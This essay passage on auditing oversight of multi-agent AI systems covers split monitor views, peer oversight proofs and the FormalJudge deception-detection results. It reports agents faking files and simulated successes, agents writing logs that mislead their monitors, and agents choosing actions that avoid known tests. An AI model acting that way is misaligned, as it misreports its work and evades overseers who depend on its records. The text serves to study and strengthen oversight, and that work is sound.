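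Companies can sometimes widen their view without handing over all their records. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This approach is well suited to detecting a fraud ring that moves from bank to bank, because no single bank sees all of the ring's activity.

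### When statistics are enough

Few companies need certainty about every payment. If North and South exceed the limit on one day in a thousand and the losses are small, their employer may reasonably accept the risk. But the two separate monitors can't measure that rate, so the employer has to learn it another way.

Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers by adding known failures to their queue and counting how many they catch. The theory of views suggests pairing each failure with an acceptable case that looks the same to the reviewer. For example, a day on which both agents pay $6,000 would be paired with a day on which only North does. A reviewer who sees only North's transcript must object equally often to both, so a reviewer who catches 30% of such violations also raises false alarms on 30% of the matching days.

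Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how ordinary reviewers and reviewers with enough time and resources perform on past cases. Failures that only the second group catches point to a skill gap. If both groups miss a failure, the cause may be an observation gap, which the company can test by giving the second group more records.

Statistical tests also assume that future failures will resemble those in the test. An agent that learns how the monitors divide the transcripts could choose payments that no test included.

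### Agents that shape what overseers see

Unlike Amornbunchornvej's agents, which always report truthfully, AI agents may report falsely. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which agents that ran into obstacles created fake files and simulated successful results instead of admitting failure.

The possibility of deception doesn't weaken the conclusion about adding overseers, because it only adds more states that an overseer might confuse.

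Claims that an overseer is qualified are weaker when the agent being overseen writes the log that the overseer reads. If North writes the payment log, its monitor is in the same position as a Tester whose screen may be wrong. A bank statement that North can't edit would make the monitor qualified again. An audit therefore has to record who writes each log as well as who reads it.

### Preventing a harm without detecting it

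Another way to make a group safer is to give several agents the power to prevent each harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent *responsible* for a harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have avoided all harm whatever the others did. A system has *peer k-oversight* if, for every possible harmful outcome, at least k agents are responsible.

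In the main example, six factories take turns, each dumping one portion of a pollutant into one of three lakes. F1 and F4 can use lake A or B, F2 and F5 can use B or C, and F3 and F6 can use A or C. The fish in a lake die if all four factories that can reach it dump there, which happens to one of the lakes in 12 of the 64 possible outcomes.

Suppose an AI agent called Red runs F1 and F4, Amber runs F2 and F5, and Green runs F3 and F6. If the fish in lake A die, Red and Green must each have dumped both their portions there. When their second turns came, only lake A was still in danger, and either agent could have saved its fish by using another lake, so both are responsible. The same reasoning applies to the other lakes, so the system has two-oversight.

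Two agents are enough for this. If Pink runs F1, F2 and F3, and Purple runs F4, F5 and F6, either can protect every lake by putting one portion in each, because the other can add at most two portions to any lake.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that this is a general rule. If any division of control gives k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. The proof gives each decision point a rank that meets these conditions:

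- Harmful endings have rank 0 and safe endings have rank infinity.
- No step lowers the rank by more than 1.
- At every decision point, at least one option doesn't lower the rank.

Suppose the starting point has rank k or higher. For each number a from 1 to k, agent a controls all the points of rank a. A path to harm must pass from rank a to rank a − 1 at some step, and agent a controls the point where it does. Agent a could therefore have prevented the harm by following a rule of never lowering the rank. This is true of all k agents, so each of them is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov show that a suitable ranking exists whenever k-oversight is possible, and that a program can find one in polynomial time.

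The six factories can even support three-oversight, although the paper doesn't mention this. If Pink runs the first three factories and each of the last three has its own agent, then Pink and the two later agents whose factories reach a lake are all responsible if its fish die. This uses four agents, so by the theorem three must be enough. In one three-agent solution, Pink still runs the first three factories, a second agent runs F4, and a third runs F6. The second agent also runs F5 if lake C holds two portions after the first three turns. Otherwise, the third agent runs it.

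Mohsen and Naumov suggest peer oversight as protection against unreliable AI agents, with two-oversight guarding against a single rogue agent. But an agent that can prevent a harm may be unable to detect it. Suppose Red, Amber and Green each see only their own dumping. Whatever Red does with its two portions, whether all the fish survive depends on what the others do, so Red never knows whether they all survived, and neither do Amber and Green.

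| Who controls the factories | Agents responsible for each harm | Can one of them always tell whether all the fish survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Red controls all six | 1 | Yes |
| Pink and Purple control three each | 2 | No |
| Red, Amber and Green control two each | 2 | No |

An inspector who tests the lakes can always tell, but controls no factory and so is never responsible.

Even without seeing more, Red can still help by never using the same lake twice. If any two of the three agents follow this rule, all the fish survive no matter what the third does.

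In other cases, an agent can't prevent a harm without a wider view. Suppose there are only three factories, and two portions are enough to kill the fish in a lake. If F1 uses lake A and F2 uses lake B, F3 has to use lake C. If F1 uses B and F2 uses C, F3 has to use A. A factory that can't see the others' choices has no rule that works in both cases. Mohsen and Naumov still count F3 as responsible when it makes the wrong choice, because strategies in their model may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their measure can therefore overstate how well agents with partial views protect each other.

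### A practical audit

A company can use the same ideas to audit its own oversight:

1. List the requirements, including those on relations among agents and on sequences of actions. For a vague requirement, write down some clear successes and clear failures.
2. For each overseer, record which transcripts, tools and time spans it sees, and who writes each record.
3. For each requirement, look for a success and a failure that look the same to each overseer. If some overseer has no such pair, mark the requirement "checkable by one". If every overseer has one but their combined records always separate success from failure, mark it "checkable by pooling". Otherwise, mark it "unseen".
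4. Choose a remedy, and record when somebody last made the check.

In the table, each purchasing agent has a monitor that reads one day's transcript at a time. The transcripts are accurate and include all payments, but they omit direct connections to outside computers.

| Requirement | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| North makes no single payment above $10,000 | Checkable by one | Let North's monitor block payments |
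| North and South pay a supplier at most $10,000 a day between them | Checkable by pooling | Give one monitor both transcripts, or limit each agent to $5,000 |
| North never pays the same invoice twice | Checkable by pooling records from different days | Keep a list of paid invoices |
| Neither agent sends order data over a direct outside connection | Unseen | Log these connections or block them |

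Limiting each agent to $5,000 prevents violations of the joint limit without any pooling, but it permits only 36 of the 66 acceptable combinations. If the company can neither log nor block the outside connections, it should report the last requirement as "unknown" and decide whether to run the agents anyway.

For a small system, a program can search for the pairs in the third step. For a real group of language-model agents, people have to look for them, perhaps by asking a colleague to invent a violation that leaves every record unchanged. Finding a pair proves there is a gap, but the requirement may still be uncovered if they find none.

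Coverage shows who could check a requirement but not whether anyone has, so the audit needs the date of the last check. A check also achieves little if nobody can act on its result, as when the release engineer in the earlier tests shipped a malicious package despite the security agent's objection.

### How the audit compares with published guidance

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people who oversee agents need to understand the system, observe what it does, have real control over it and intervene in time. The audit deals mainly with observation. Passi and Singh also point out that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Coverage doesn't measure complacency, since a complacent reviewer has the same view as an alert one.

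Many of Reid and colleagues' recommendations match results of the audit. They describe a "task verification gap", where someone checks each agent's work but nobody compares the final output with the user's original request. In the audit, this is a requirement that the company left off its list or never assigned to anyone. To address missing records, they recommend logging the whole chain of actions, messages and handoffs, which makes pooling possible. They also suggest testing whether people can use the logs by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished tasks from them.

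The guidance covers much that the audit omits, such as how severe each harm would be, how many cases a reviewer can handle and who is accountable for each agent. The audit can help a company choose among the recommended controls. For example, using different models may reduce shared mistakes about a record, but it won't reveal a payment missing from that record.

The recommended controls also depend on who runs the agents. A company that runs all of them can require better logs. When several companies share a system, they need an agreement about who may see what, and Passi and Singh recommend a right to inspect the records after an incident. On the open internet, there may be nobody to make such an agreement with. The Cooperative AI Foundation is still seeking oversight methods that work when agents serve different parties and overseers see only part of the system.

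### Splitting requirements into small checks

Zhou and colleagues' system, FormalJudge, automates part of this work. A language model splits a user's request into small factual questions about what an agent did. For each question, the system selects the relevant part of the trajectory, and either a simple program or a language model finds the answer. A logic solver then combines the answers.

In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the solver rejects the trip because the dates don't match. Neither booking shows the mistake by itself. The solver can compare the dates because the small checks report them to it, rather than giving a separate opinion on each booking.

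Zhou and colleagues tested the system on seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the average accuracy across those agents for three ways of using the judge.

| What the judge had to detect | Judging directly | Writing a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Broken user constraints | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deception | 65% | 75% | 94% |

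A judge with 7 billion parameters also detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters more than 90% of the time. Splitting the task can therefore help an overseer supervise agents more capable than itself.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to formal proof, but the improvement over Python probably comes mostly from better splitting and extraction. In the Paris example, any program can compare the dates once they have been extracted. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors also arise in splitting and extraction, and the solver can't correct them.

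The tests of FormalJudge don't measure an observation gap. Three language models, including the judge Claude Opus 4.5, read the full trajectories and set the "right" answers by majority vote. If an agent did something that left no trace in the trajectories, neither FormalJudge nor these models could detect it.

FormalJudge also requires a yes or no answer to each factual question, even when the trajectory doesn't contain the answer. Adding "unknown" as an option would let it mark the questions that a partial view can't settle.
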